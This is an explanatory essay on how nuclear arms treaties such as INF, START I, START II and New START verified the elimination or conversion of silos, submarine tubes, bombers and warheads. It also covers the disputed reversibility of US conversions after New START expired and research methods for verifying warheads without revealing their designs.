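The return visit was to Pervomaysk, a missile base about 240 kilometres south of Kyiv. Kozaryn (1996) reports in *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine* that Ukraine removed the warheads from one SS-19 silo there in March 1994 and the missile in March 1995. On 5 January 1996 Perry, Grachev and the Ukrainian defence minister, Valeriy Shmarov, turned three keys and blew up the silo. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, Grachev told the audience that each silo yielded 450 tons of steel for reuse.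 In the United States, crews at Grand Forks, North Dakota, began work by salvaging the silos' metal liners, according to Construction Equipment Guide.

The ministers returned on 4 June, 151 days after the explosion, and planted sunflowers where the silo had been, as a photograph from the U.S. Department of Defense (1996) shows. There was time for the 90-day display before then if the crew had finished its work within two months of the explosion.

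The department's caption lists 160 Ukrainian silos due for destruction, while the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S., Russian Defense Ministers Hail Ukrainian Disarmament* gives 176. The higher figure is probably right, since Kozaryn also mentions 176 missiles and RFE/RL (2001) counts more than 170 silos. Ukraine destroyed the last silo at Pervomaysk on 30 October 2001. A year later, according to UNIAN, the country's SS-24 missile sites had been returned to the local community as farmland.

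Under New START, the United States used a less destructive method at Malmstrom. *Air Force Completes Demolition of 50 Minuteman III Silos Under New START* (Schneider and Bradley, 2014) reports that at the last of 50 silos, workers buried the 110-ton door and packed the launch tube with dirt. Removing the dirt would be easier than rebuilding eight metres of shaft, but a satellite could still detect the digging.

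### Cutting the tubes out of a submarine

A submarine can sail to a shipyard, but its missile tubes pass through the hull, so removing them means cutting the boat open. START I required this work to be done at declared yards and again relied on satellites to check it. Elimination began once the boat was in position, with its tubes empty and their hatches open or removed. The owner could then eliminate the tubes in one of two ways.

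The owner could remove the submarine's whole missile section within 270 days. Or it could remove the tubes, their reinforcement, and all the parts of the inner and outer hulls and the superstructure that the tubes passed through, within 180 days. It also had to cut each tube in half and leave the halves in the open near the boat until the work was complete.

If the owner chose to cut out the tubes, the submarine had to stay visible for at least ten days after notice of completion. According to the American commentary, this was meant to stop a navy from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment, or from starting to rebuild it before the other side had finished looking. The period was much shorter than the 90 days for a bomber, but satellites could also watch the boat throughout the cutting. The Soviet Union also assured the United States that it would cut the hull well outside the outermost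 tubes, presumably so that nothing shaped to hold them would remain. A boat that had lost its whole missile section had no extra display period, probably because the gap was obvious.

The owner could then close the hull with new sections and use the submarine for something else. The rebuilt boat had to look different enough from a missile submarine for satellites to tell them apart, and it could not have vertical launch tubes wide enough for its owner's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. According to the commentary, this let a navy turn a retired boat into a cruise missile submarine that could not carry ballistic missiles again. Diameter is a good property to limit because changing the electronics or fittings cannot make a missile fit into a tube narrower than itself.

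Satellites could not see work done under a roof, so a submarine had to stay in view the whole time its owner was eliminating its missile tubes. A navy could use a covered hall if it was only converting the tubes to take a different missile, but it had to report when the submarine came out because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, satellites might miss the departure.

Bellona (2008) reports that by October 2008 the American programme that paid for much of this work in the former Soviet Union had destroyed 496 silos, 456 submarine launchers and 31 missile submarines.

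### Shelters and open launch pads

The INF Treaty required the destruction of the fixed structures that housed SS-20 launchers and the shelters on Pershing II launch pads, but it covered no silos. Under its elimination protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner had to take down the building, remove it from its foundation, and dig up or blow up the foundation. The remains had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had seen them.

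The negotiators probably cared about garages because a garage could hide a launcher from satellites. Destroying the foundation made the garage harder to replace quickly and left a mark on the ground that an analyst could recognise after the building was gone.

START I applied the same procedure to the fixed structures for mobile intercontinental missiles but shortened the wait, which lasted 90 days or until an inspection. Inspectors visiting the base for another reason, such as checking declared data, could also look at the remains.

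START I also covered soft-site launchers, which are fixed launchers on land without a silo. The owner had to move the launch equipment and fuel tanks at least 1,000 metres away, then dig up or blast an area at least 20 metres across to a depth of at least two metres. The time limits were the same as for silos. The 1974 procedures had only required the owner to make a 20-metre circle unusable, so START I added a measurable depth here too. A launch pad has no shaft beneath it, so two metres is enough to break it up.

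### When a half-destroyed launcher stopped counting

Satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo contains a missile. START I avoided this problem by counting a silo as loaded until its owner had destroyed it to the required depth, so removing the missile alone did not count as a reduction.

| Item under START I | Time allowed | Further display | When it stopped counting |
|---|---|---|---|
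| Silo | 180 days | 90 days | On reaching the required depth |
| Submarine tubes, whole section removed | 270 days | None | On removal of all hatches and the superstructure over them |
| Submarine tubes, cut out | 180 days | At least 10 days after notice | On removal of all hatches and the superstructure over them |
| Soft-site launcher | 180 days | 90 days | After removal of equipment and destruction of the pad |
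| Fixed structure for mobile launchers | No set limit | 90 days or until inspection | On destruction of the foundation |

This rule kept many empty launchers in the official count. The figure of 966 launchers for intercontinental missiles in the former Soviet Union in July 1996 included those that were out of service but still awaiting destruction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In June 1998, crews at Grand Forks removed the last missile from the 150 silos due to be destroyed. The first implosion was on 6 October 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *First of 150 Minuteman III Missile Silos Destroyed* (1999), and the last was on 24 August 2001, according to its *Last Minuteman III Missile Silo Destroyed*. The last silo therefore counted as a deployed missile for more than three years after its missile was removed.

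Submarine tubes stopped counting much earlier in the process, while they were still in the hull. Bombers similarly stopped counting at the first cut. According to the commentary, the bomber deadline was meant to prevent a build-up of aircraft that no longer counted but had not been fully destroyed. The submarine deadlines presumably had the same purpose.

START I also counted silos that were still under construction. A silo began to count when the digging and concrete work were complete or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first, so a country could not avoid the limit by leaving a silo almost finished.

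Satellites also could not show what had happened to the missiles. START I did not require an owner to destroy a missile along with its silo, and the Air Force moved missiles from Grand Forks into the converted silos at Malmstrom. Russia could confirm by satellite that 150 holes had appeared in North Dakota, but it had to rely on American declarations and on inspections elsewhere to follow the missiles.

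## Conversion and exhibition instead of destruction

Both treaties let a country keep some missiles, launchers and bombers instead of destroying them, if it first made them unfit for their old task. A blown-up silo or a bomber without its tail is easy to recognise as destroyed, but these objects looked much as they always had, so the other side had to judge whether they could still do what the treaty limited.

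### Museum pieces and ground trainers

The INF Treaty let each side keep 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers for static display, once it had made them unusable. This posed little risk to the other side. Fifteen missiles were less than 2 per cent of the 846 that the United States had declared, and less than 1 per cent of the Soviet Union's 1,846. A country that secretly repaired all its exhibits would have gained 15 ageing missiles that it could not legally test, and their absence from museums would have been conspicuous.

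START I's conversion and elimination protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required the owner to make an exhibit "inoperable and unusable" but did not specify how. Unless the exhibit was a silo, the owner had to take it somewhere inspectors could examine it, and the other side had 30 days after being notified to send them. START I also capped the number of exhibits. An owner that took an item off display had to destroy it by the usual procedure, so it could not use museums to store weapons for later use.

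Air forces also keep old bombers on the ground to train crews. To take a bomber off the main count this way, the owner had to remove at least a third of each wing or the entire vertical stabiliser (the upright tail fin), then keep the aircraft visible to satellites for 90 days. The protocol did not provide for an inspection, presumably because a satellite photograph would show the shortened wings or the missing fin.

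These rules were looser than those for destroying a bomber, where the cuts through the fuselage had to avoid assembly joints. The protocol did not say where or how to remove a trainer's fin, so an owner could apparently have unbolted the fin and kept it. The main protection was that the aircraft could not fly without alterations that a satellite had a fair chance of seeing. START I also required the owner to cut up a trainer it no longer used.

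### Bombers that stayed in service

A converted bomber was harder to check than a trainer because it went back to flying. START I sorted bombers by whether they could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear weapons, only non-nuclear weapons, or no weapons for attacking the ground. A country could move a bomber down this list by altering it, and had the most reason to do so with the first group, because those bombers counted for the most warheads.

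For each step down, a crew had to modify every weapons bay that could hold the weapons in question. It also had to remove or modify the external joints that held those weapons, or the pylons from which they hung. These changes had to leave the bomber "incapable of carrying" the weapons.

The protocol gave no measurement for that phrase. Under START I's depth rule for silos, an analyst could check a number without knowing anything about missiles, but an inspector looking into a weapons bay had to know how a cruise missile was normally mounted and whether something else in the bay might hold one. Still, a bomber needs physical attachment points to carry a missile, and an inspector can see whether they are missing.

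After the work was finished, the owner could not fly the bomber and had to move it directly to a viewing site at the same facility. The other side had 20 days from the bomber's arrival to inspect it. The bomber changed category only after the inspection, or after the 20 days if no inspectors came. The protocol gives no reason for the ban on flying, which probably made it harder to substitute another aircraft or do further work out of sight.

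Twenty days was much shorter than the 90 days a destroyed bomber had to lie in the open. A longer wait would have added little, because a satellite cannot see into a weapons bay, so the period only had to give inspectors time to arrive. After they left, the bomber returned to service, and a crew could in principle have reversed the work in any hangar. The other side's best protection was to check the bomber again at a later inspection.

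### A ring in the silo

START II had a better test for converted silos. It would have banned Russia's SS-18, a very large missile that could carry ten warheads, but let Russia reuse up to 90 of the missile's silos for a smaller, single-warhead missile. This would have saved Russia the cost of building new silos, but the United States would have needed to know that the old ones could no longer hold an SS-18.

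Under START II's protocol, a crew would have removed the missile and its canister and filled the bottom five metres of the silo with concrete. It would then have fitted a ring no more than 2.9 metres in diameter into the upper part of the shaft, so that nobody could remove the ring without destroying it. The SS-18 was about three metres wide, so it would not have fitted through. American inspectors could have checked the concrete by watching it being poured or by measuring the silo's depth before and after, and they could have measured the ring.

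START II's procedure for converting SS-18 silos combined the advantages of conversion and destruction. The silo would have stayed useful, but an inspector could have confirmed with a tape measure that an SS-18 no longer fitted, whatever the electronics in the silo could do. To reverse the conversion, Russia would have had to cut out the ring, break up five metres of concrete at the bottom of a deep shaft, and avoid detection by later inspections. The procedure was never used, because START II never entered into force.

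### Wires, boxes and sealed tubes

In New START's first year, the United States held a one-time exhibition to show Russia that its B-1B bombers were "no longer capable of employing nuclear armaments", according to a State Department release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A bomber might be able to carry a nuclear weapon but lack the equipment to arm and release it, so an inspector judging whether it could *employ* one had to consider the wiring as well as the attachment points.

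A single exhibition was reasonable for the B-1B because the United States had given up the nuclear role for the whole type, so any B-1B with nuclear equipment would have been evidence of a violation. The B-52H was more difficult because the Air Force wanted some B-52Hs to keep their nuclear role. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about an early plan to convert "roughly 28" B-52Hs.

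*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that the Air Force converted 41 bombers to a non-nuclear role. It had begun the work by September 2015 and finished by March 2017. Thirty of the converted aircraft are in the active fleet, alongside 46 that kept their nuclear role. Ten are in storage at Davis-Monthan, and one was lost in an accident.

The Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines that carry the Trident missile, 56 tubes in all. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the Navy's strategic missile programmes, confirmed in a statement to the Senate that there are 14 of these submarines, each with 20 operational tubes. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* describes the disabled tubes as sealed off, but wrongly puts the number of submarines at ten.

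On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia formally objected to both sets of conversions, telling the United States that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. The 41 bombers and 56 tubes total 97, about an eighth of the 800 launchers and bombers that the treaty allowed each side, which was enough to matter for the limits.

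A letter that Russia sent that year, which The Wall Street Journal obtained and published, described what the Air Force had changed on the B-52s. As quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, it listed the following steps:

- removing the "nuclear code enabling switch", evidently part of the system for unlocking the weapons, and an interconnection box
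- mounting a plate to inhibit the switch
- removing the relevant cable connectors
- capping the relevant bundles of wire

An inspector could see that a box was missing and its wires were capped. It was much harder to confirm that the wires were dead, or that no other equipment on the aircraft could do the box's job. New START's negotiators had agreed in detail on what inspectors could bring, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. To test the electronics, Russian inspectors would have needed far more intrusive tools and some understanding of how an American bomber arms its nuclear weapons, which the Air Force is unlikely to have wanted to explain.

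The sealed tubes raised the same problem in a simpler form, because they were still in the hull. START I, by contrast, had required a navy to cut out the tubes before using a submarine for another purpose. Inspectors could check that a tube was shut on the day they came, but they learned little from this about how long it would take to reopen.

The United States maintained that its conversions complied with New START. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from conflating two questions: whether the bombers and tubes could be used for nuclear weapons in their converted state, and whether the United States could easily make them usable again. Scappatura and Tanter report that Russian officials accepted that inspectors could verify the conversion procedure, but objected that nobody could visually confirm that its effects were irreversible.

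The Russian side was largely right that the bomber conversions were reversible, and some Americans saw this as an advantage. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, called the conversions "a hedge against future uncertainty". Reversibility does not show that the United States broke the treaty, or that any converted bomber could have used a nuclear weapon without further work, since an aircraft can be disabled and still be easy to restore later.

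The two governments do not appear to have settled the dispute. TWZ found it unclear what further steps, if any, the Air Force had taken to meet Russia's concerns. Inspections stopped in 2020, so examining more aircraft could no longer resolve the matter. Russia was still dissatisfied when it suspended participation in the treaty in February 2023, just over five years after its formal complaint.

A physical obstacle like START II's ring might have settled whether the submarine tubes could still launch Tridents, since the missile would no longer fit. But it would also have made the tubes much more expensive to reopen. So a government that wants to be able to restore a weapon has a reason to choose the conversion its rival finds least convincing.

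### What the United States has authorised

Once New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States was legally free to reverse both conversions. It had already prepared by passing a law covering the bombers and providing money for the submarine tubes.

| | B-52H bombers | Submarine tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Number that could be restored | 30 active, 10 in storage | 56 |
| Money | Estimate of $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft | $62 million provided in July 2025 |
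| Average cost per item | About $150,000 | About $1.1 million |
| Expected time | Legal deadline at the end of 2029 | Several months, if not years |
| Confirmed restorations | None | None |

The averages are only a rough guide. The figure for the tubes assumes that Congress meant the $62 million to cover all 56.

The bomber provision, section 1626 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, lets the Secretary of the Air Force restore the converted B-52s now that New START has ended. Joe Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024. Scappatura and Tanter call the reconversion "Congressionally-mandated" in their introduction, but later explain that the law only permits it and that the administration would have to order it. TWZ also reads the law as permissive.

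The two accounts differ on timing. According to TWZ, the law did not indicate how long the work would take. Scappatura and Tanter quote a requirement to start making the aircraft available for nuclear certification within 30 days of the treaty's expiry, and to finish by 31 December 2029. Their account is probably more reliable because they quote the wording directly. If the Air Force decided to go ahead, it would have had to start by 7 March 2026 and would have almost four years to finish. The deadline is weak evidence of how long a single aircraft takes, because the Air Force could spread the work over the whole period.

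The $4.5 million figure comes from the Air Force. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported it while Congress was considering the proposal. Brian Knight, a B-52 programme office official, would not go into detail but described the work as "relatively easy". Gunzinger thought the wiring was probably still in place and that crews could reinstall the parts they had removed.

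Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued instead that restoring the bombers would cost "a great deal of money", on top of the cost of keeping the B-52 flying to 2050. The two claims may be about different costs. An estimate of $150,000 per aircraft seems plausible for refitting a switch, a box and some cables, but less plausible as the full cost of a larger nuclear bomber force, which also needs trained crews, certification, guarded storage and weapons.

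The timing for the submarines depends largely on when they are in port. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the Navy could reopen the tubes as each submarine returns from patrol, and considers this one of the first steps the American military is likely to take. The Federation of American Scientists expects resistance within the government. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, gave CFR a likely reason. He thought the Pentagon would want to avoid anything that competed with its programmes to replace the existing missiles, submarines and bombers.

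### What it has done

There is no public confirmation that the United States has restored any bombers or tubes, or that a president has ordered it to. Officials have mostly said that they are ready to do so. In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, said the Air Force had "the capability and capacity" to add nuclear weapons to its bombers and land-based missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, spoke in Geneva the day after New START expired. Liang reports that he said the United States kept "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president directed.

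The same month, a Global Strike Command spokesperson told TWZ that the command could restore the whole B-52 fleet to a nuclear role if the president ordered it, but would not comment on its forces' current posture. TWZ noted that the government had not set out any specific plan to enlarge the arsenal.

On 10 February 2026, five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines than the treaty had allowed. If that is right, the Navy must have reopened some tubes, since the treaty had left the other 20 on each submarine available for missiles. That would have been remarkably quick, since the Federation of American Scientists expected the work to take at least several months. TRT World described reactivating the tubes only as a potential step.

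Later evidence also counts against Semafor's account. Lieutenant Commander Andrea Howard wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (U.S. Naval Institute magazine, October 2026) that 20 tubes per submarine "remain operational after New START conversion". She was arguing that the Navy has too few tubes, so she had good reason to mention any that it had reopened. Her figure could be out of date for one or two submarines, but it makes it unlikely that the Navy had reopened many tubes by then.

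Outsiders would find it hard to be certain whether the Air Force had restored a converted bomber's nuclear capability, because the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended. According to TWZ, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, which the conventional aircraft lack. New antennas on a converted bomber would suggest that it had been restored, but their absence does not prove that the wiring inside is still disconnected.

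The conversions have therefore not yet been fully tested. The estimates suggest that the bombers would be cheap to restore and the tubes considerably more expensive, but no one has completed either job, so we don't know how long they would take. The lack of action is also poor evidence that the work is difficult, because the United States has easier ways to deploy more warheads.

The bomber force is limited by its supply of missiles. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 aircraft that kept their nuclear role could already carry 920. Scappatura and Tanter estimate that only about 500 such missiles are assigned to the force, enough to fill 25 bombers. Restoring the nuclear role of another 30 aircraft would raise the theoretical capacity to 1,520 without adding any missiles. The Air Force could still use the additional aircraft to spread its missiles out, and the extra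 capacity may matter more once a replacement missile now in development enters service. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the quickest way to deploy more warheads is to load stored weapons onto bombers that are already nuclear-capable, which would take days or weeks.

The Navy could similarly add warheads to its existing Trident missiles instead of refilling its disabled tubes. The Federation estimates that each missile now carries an average of four or five warheads and could carry eight. It considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads realistic, although this would take many months. Filling all 56 disabled tubes with missiles carrying the current average would add 224 to 280 warheads.

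Those tubes would also need 56 more missiles. Wolfe (2026) told Congress in April, in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, that building more of the current Trident was not practical because some parts are obsolete and the industrial base is too weak. The next version is not due to enter the fleet until 2039. Any missiles for the reopened tubes would have to come from existing stocks, which the Navy needs for the first eight Columbia-class submarines. It plans to start loading those submarines in fiscal year 2030. They will have 16 tubes each, so the Navy would be paying to reopen tubes on boats it is about to replace with ones that have fewer.

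## Warheads and fissile material that were kept

Neither the INF Treaty nor START I required countries to dismantle nuclear warheads. A country could remove a missile's warhead, store it, and destroy the rest of the missile in front of inspectors.

### What owners could remove first

The INF elimination protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed a missile's owner to remove the "nuclear warhead device" and the guidance elements, which steer the missile, before it arrived at the elimination site. The crew there crushed the empty re-entry vehicles with the front section, but nobody had to say where the nuclear device had gone.

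START I let owners keep slightly more, because they did not have to destroy the re-entry vehicles they removed from a mobile missile before the inspection. An owner could therefore store each warhead in its re-entry vehicle, ready to fit to another missile of the same type. New START did not change this. According to the Arms Control Association, neither treaty tracked or limited warheads once they were off their launchers.

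The Soviet Union raised the issue of warheads once, late in the INF talks, when it insisted that the treaty cover the American warheads for West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The two sides agreed that the United States would bring the re-entry vehicles home and eliminate them in the last 15 days of the three-year elimination period. The United States would follow the ordinary procedure, which did not cover the nuclear devices.

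The White House sent the Senate an analysis with three reasons for the exemption. Destroying warheads and guidance sets would be "meaningless" unless the treaty also banned making new ones. Such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small. The United States also needed the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that the United States had requested the exemption. It also gave a reason that the analysis left out, which was that Soviet observers would have learned too much about how the warheads were designed.

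The treaties treated missiles and warheads differently mostly because of production. The INF Treaty banned new missiles, but neither government was ready to stop making warheads.

### The objection in the Senate

Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, called the survival of the warheads a fatal flaw. "The missile is the carrying case, and the warhead goes boom and kills you," he said at a hearing in January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Call Helms’ INF Criticism a ‘Red Herring’*. He argued that the Soviet Union could mount the warheads from its SS-20s on other missiles.

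The chief American negotiator, Max Kampelman, replied that both countries were free to produce new nuclear material, so it mattered little if they kept the old material. His colleague Maynard Glitman pointed out that a warhead still needs a missile: "It's very hard to pick up this nuclear device and throw it at somebody." Senator Richard Lugar compared Helms's idea to putting a 1935 engine in a 1988 Cadillac, which he thought conceivable but hardly practical.

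Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms adviser, was more cautious. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that he did not know whether warheads could feasibly be moved from medium-range to long-range missiles, because the two systems were very different. He accepted that the Soviet Union could aim long-range missiles at the same European targets, but called this a waste of expensive weapons.

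These replies were fairly convincing about the military danger but less reliable about what the treaty required. Glitman also told the committee that the treaty made the warheads inoperable and saved only the fissile material inside. But the protocol let an owner remove the whole nuclear device, and The Texas Observer reported that autumn that the United States would keep its warheads intact. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Defends U.S. Testimony on Missile Pact* reports that Helms later accused the administration of giving the misleading impression that the treaty required the destruction of warheads, and he seems to have been right on that narrow point.

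Kampelman's reply also fits poorly with the official analysis. If the old material mattered so little, the United States had no strong reason to insist on keeping it. This troubled few senators, and only five voted against the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*.

### From missile to bomb

The United States soon did something close to what Helms had warned the Soviet Union might do. According to Brookings, it rebuilt the Pershing II's W85 warheads as B61-10 gravity bombs and sent them back to Europe. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website and a weaker source, dates the start of production engineering to April 1989 and of quantity production to June 1990. If those dates are right, the first bombs were ready almost a year before the Army burned its last Pershing II.

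The United States brought the warheads back into use, but this required about 14 months of engineering and production work, and the aircraft that carried them took far longer than a Pershing to reach a target. The treaty had removed a fast missile from Europe without reducing the number of nuclear devices available for use there.

The B61-10 is gone, but a more recent model, the B61-12, has taken over its role. American officials described the B61-12 as a consolidation of four older models, including the B61-10, according to Kristensen's *Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb Increase Further*. That does not mean the B61-12 contains any part of a Pershing warhead.

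The ground-launched cruise missile carried the W84 warhead. Hans Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the United States finished producing about 400 W84s in 1988, after the INF Treaty had made them redundant. They stayed in military storage until the government formally retired them in 2006 and 2007. A few years later, when technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas began dismantling them, about 380 were awaiting dismantlement or reuse. The responsible agency told Kristensen that it would be premature to assume it would scrap the components, because it was assessing all retired warheads for possible reuse.

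The W84 supports Glitman's argument. It had more safety and security features than any other American warhead, yet it stayed in storage for almost two decades without its missile. But the W85 shows that the argument holds only while nobody has a reason to adapt the warhead for another use.

Arming all 654 Soviet SS-20s would have taken 1,962 warheads. The INF Treaty gave the United States no right to find out what became of the warheads.

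### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

If a treaty did require countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would first have to confirm that the objects handed over were real, as they did with the SS-20 missiles at Kapustin Yar. But no government would let a rival measure a warhead as freely as a missile.

Even a single measurement of a warhead can reveal a lot about its design. In the Black Sea Experiment of 1989, the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to record the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes the resulting publications as probably the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built.

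Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a test must catch deliberate fakes, accept genuine warheads, and avoid collecting sensitive information. Meeting any two of these requirements is fairly easy. For example, a detailed radiation spectrum would catch fakes and accept genuine warheads, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

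In template matching, inspectors compare each object with a "golden copy", a warhead they have good reason to believe is real. They can get one by choosing a deployed missile at random and having the owner remove its warhead. To cheat, the owner would have to keep dummies on missiles it might need in a war, without knowing which missile the inspectors would pick. The inspectors can then check whether other objects match the copy without learning what either contains.

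An information barrier is a device that takes a detailed measurement, analyses it internally and shows only the verdict, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The owner fears that it stores or transmits secret data, while the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. Modern chips make that trust harder to establish, because they contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Researchers have proposed building information barriers from 1980s computers, whose chips have components large enough to examine.

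### Neutrons and bubbles

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested a method that never records the secret data. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The researchers applied this idea using a beam of fast neutrons and a row of seven detectors.

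Each detector holds tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. Dense parts of an object block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form in the detectors behind them. The pattern across the row is a crude picture of the object's interior, which a warhead's owner wants to keep secret.

The owner therefore exposes the detectors in private beforehand. It gives each one as many bubbles as the warhead will later prevent:

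preload = *N* − expected count behind a genuine warhead

Here *N* is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the way, about 1,200 in the experiment. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one detector. The owner preloads 500, so the detector holds about 1,200 after the test. Every other detector also ends up with about 1,200, with a random variation of about 35. The inspector could have predicted that result without a warhead in the room, so she learns nothing about the design. If a dummy lets through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles, the total is 1,300, which differs from the expected figure by nearly three times the usual variation.

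An owner might try to preload the detectors to match a dummy. To prevent this, it has to prepare a set of detectors for every object, including the golden copy, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose there are *n* objects, of which only the golden copy is real. The owner's best plan is to prepare one genuine preload and *n* − 1 fake ones, and hope that the genuine one lands on the golden copy. If β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch, the owner gets away with it with a probability of at most:

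1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, the chance of passing the test is 19 per cent. If the inspector repeats the test with new preloads and a new random choice, the chance of passing both times falls below 4 per cent.

The researchers used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, hidden under a hood, in place of a warhead. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four with an altered pattern, exposing each ten times. The method could confirm a match without revealing the pattern, and could detect arrangements that differed significantly.

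This was a proof of principle. The researchers tested from one angle and at one neutron energy, with no uranium or plutonium. The method also protects the warhead's design only if the owner is honest. If the owner presents a dummy, the detectors show how it differs from the genuine warhead, which may reveal part of the design. Philippe and colleagues think this could deter cheating. A mistake in the preloads would presumably leak information in the same way, even if the owner were honest.

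### Five hundred components

The 2026 experiment by Kowitt and colleagues again used an information barrier, but with no digital electronics in the measurement path. Different isotopes, or variants of an element, absorb neutrons at different energies. Neutrons with more energy travel faster and reach the detector sooner, so their energy can be worked out from their arrival time. An inspector can check for a particular isotope by counting the neutrons that arrive in a narrow window of time, without seeing the whole spectrum.

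The researchers built a circuit from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre across. It blocks every signal outside time windows the two sides would have agreed in advance, and shows the count on a row of lights. The raw signal, which might contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts. An inspector could X-ray the parts or take a sample of them apart.

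Even the restricted counts might reveal how much uranium an object contains. The system therefore adds a uranium foil whose thickness the owner keeps secret, an idea from earlier work at MIT. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes how the foil and detector stay in place while the owner swaps the golden copy for the object under test. The foil changes both readings in the same way, so the inspector can compare them but cannot work out the contents from them.

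The tests used plates of highly enriched uranium in place of the golden copy and plates of depleted uranium in place of a hoax. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed with one another, and the depleted plates gave a clearly different count. Telling these two materials apart is much easier than catching a carefully made fake warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could tamper with a component in the factory, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the neutron source.

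*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that governments exchange encrypted commitments about individual warheads, so that they could later prove their declarations were consistent without publishing the underlying data. Such a scheme could expose a government that changed its records, but inspectors would still need a physical test to show that a declared warhead was real.

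### Attempts to close the gap

Governments came closest to covering warheads in the 1990s. In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on the outline of a START III treaty. It would have limited each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed long-range warheads and included measures on the transparency of warhead stocks and the destruction of warheads. Formal negotiations were to begin once START II entered into force, but it never did.

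The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1996, had the narrower aim of letting the agency's inspectors confirm that fissile material from weapons was not returned to weapons. The participants developed an information barrier that checked a few agreed attributes instead of comparing an object with a template. For plutonium, it would show whether the metal was present, was weapons-grade and exceeded a set amount. A lump of plutonium could pass all three checks without ever having been in a warhead. The work ended in 2002, and neither country placed any material under the arrangement.

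A commercial deal achieved much more. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, diluted into fuel for power stations. Deliveries lasted until 2013. The uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, by the usual estimate.

Russian plants cut the metal into shavings, turned it into a gas and mixed it with uranium of much lower enrichment (the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). American monitors visited the plants, and instruments on the pipes measured the flow and enrichment of the gas before and after mixing, which had to balance. With typical values, one kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment and 29.5 kilograms at 1.5 per cent make 30.5 kilograms at 4.4 per cent. Without the weapon-grade uranium, the product could not have reached that level unless there was another source of enriched uranium.

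The monitoring was relatively easy because the uranium was in shavings and gas, which do not reveal a weapon's secret shape. For the same reason, the monitoring could not show which weapons the uranium came from, or whether it came from weapons at all. The Americans did not watch the dismantling. Some of the SS-20s' uranium may have ended up in American power stations, but nobody could have traced it there. The dilution was hard to reverse mainly because the fuel left Russia and American reactors burned it. Russia could still enrich new uranium, and it kept a large stock of weapon-grade material outside the sale.

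### Putting warheads back on missiles

Neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed, so each could load them again once New START expired. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates how many warheads each country could deploy from existing stocks. Its bomber figures count weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed.

| | US deployed | US maximum | Russia deployed | Russia maximum | Time needed |
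|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 | Months (about six for the US) |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 | Years |
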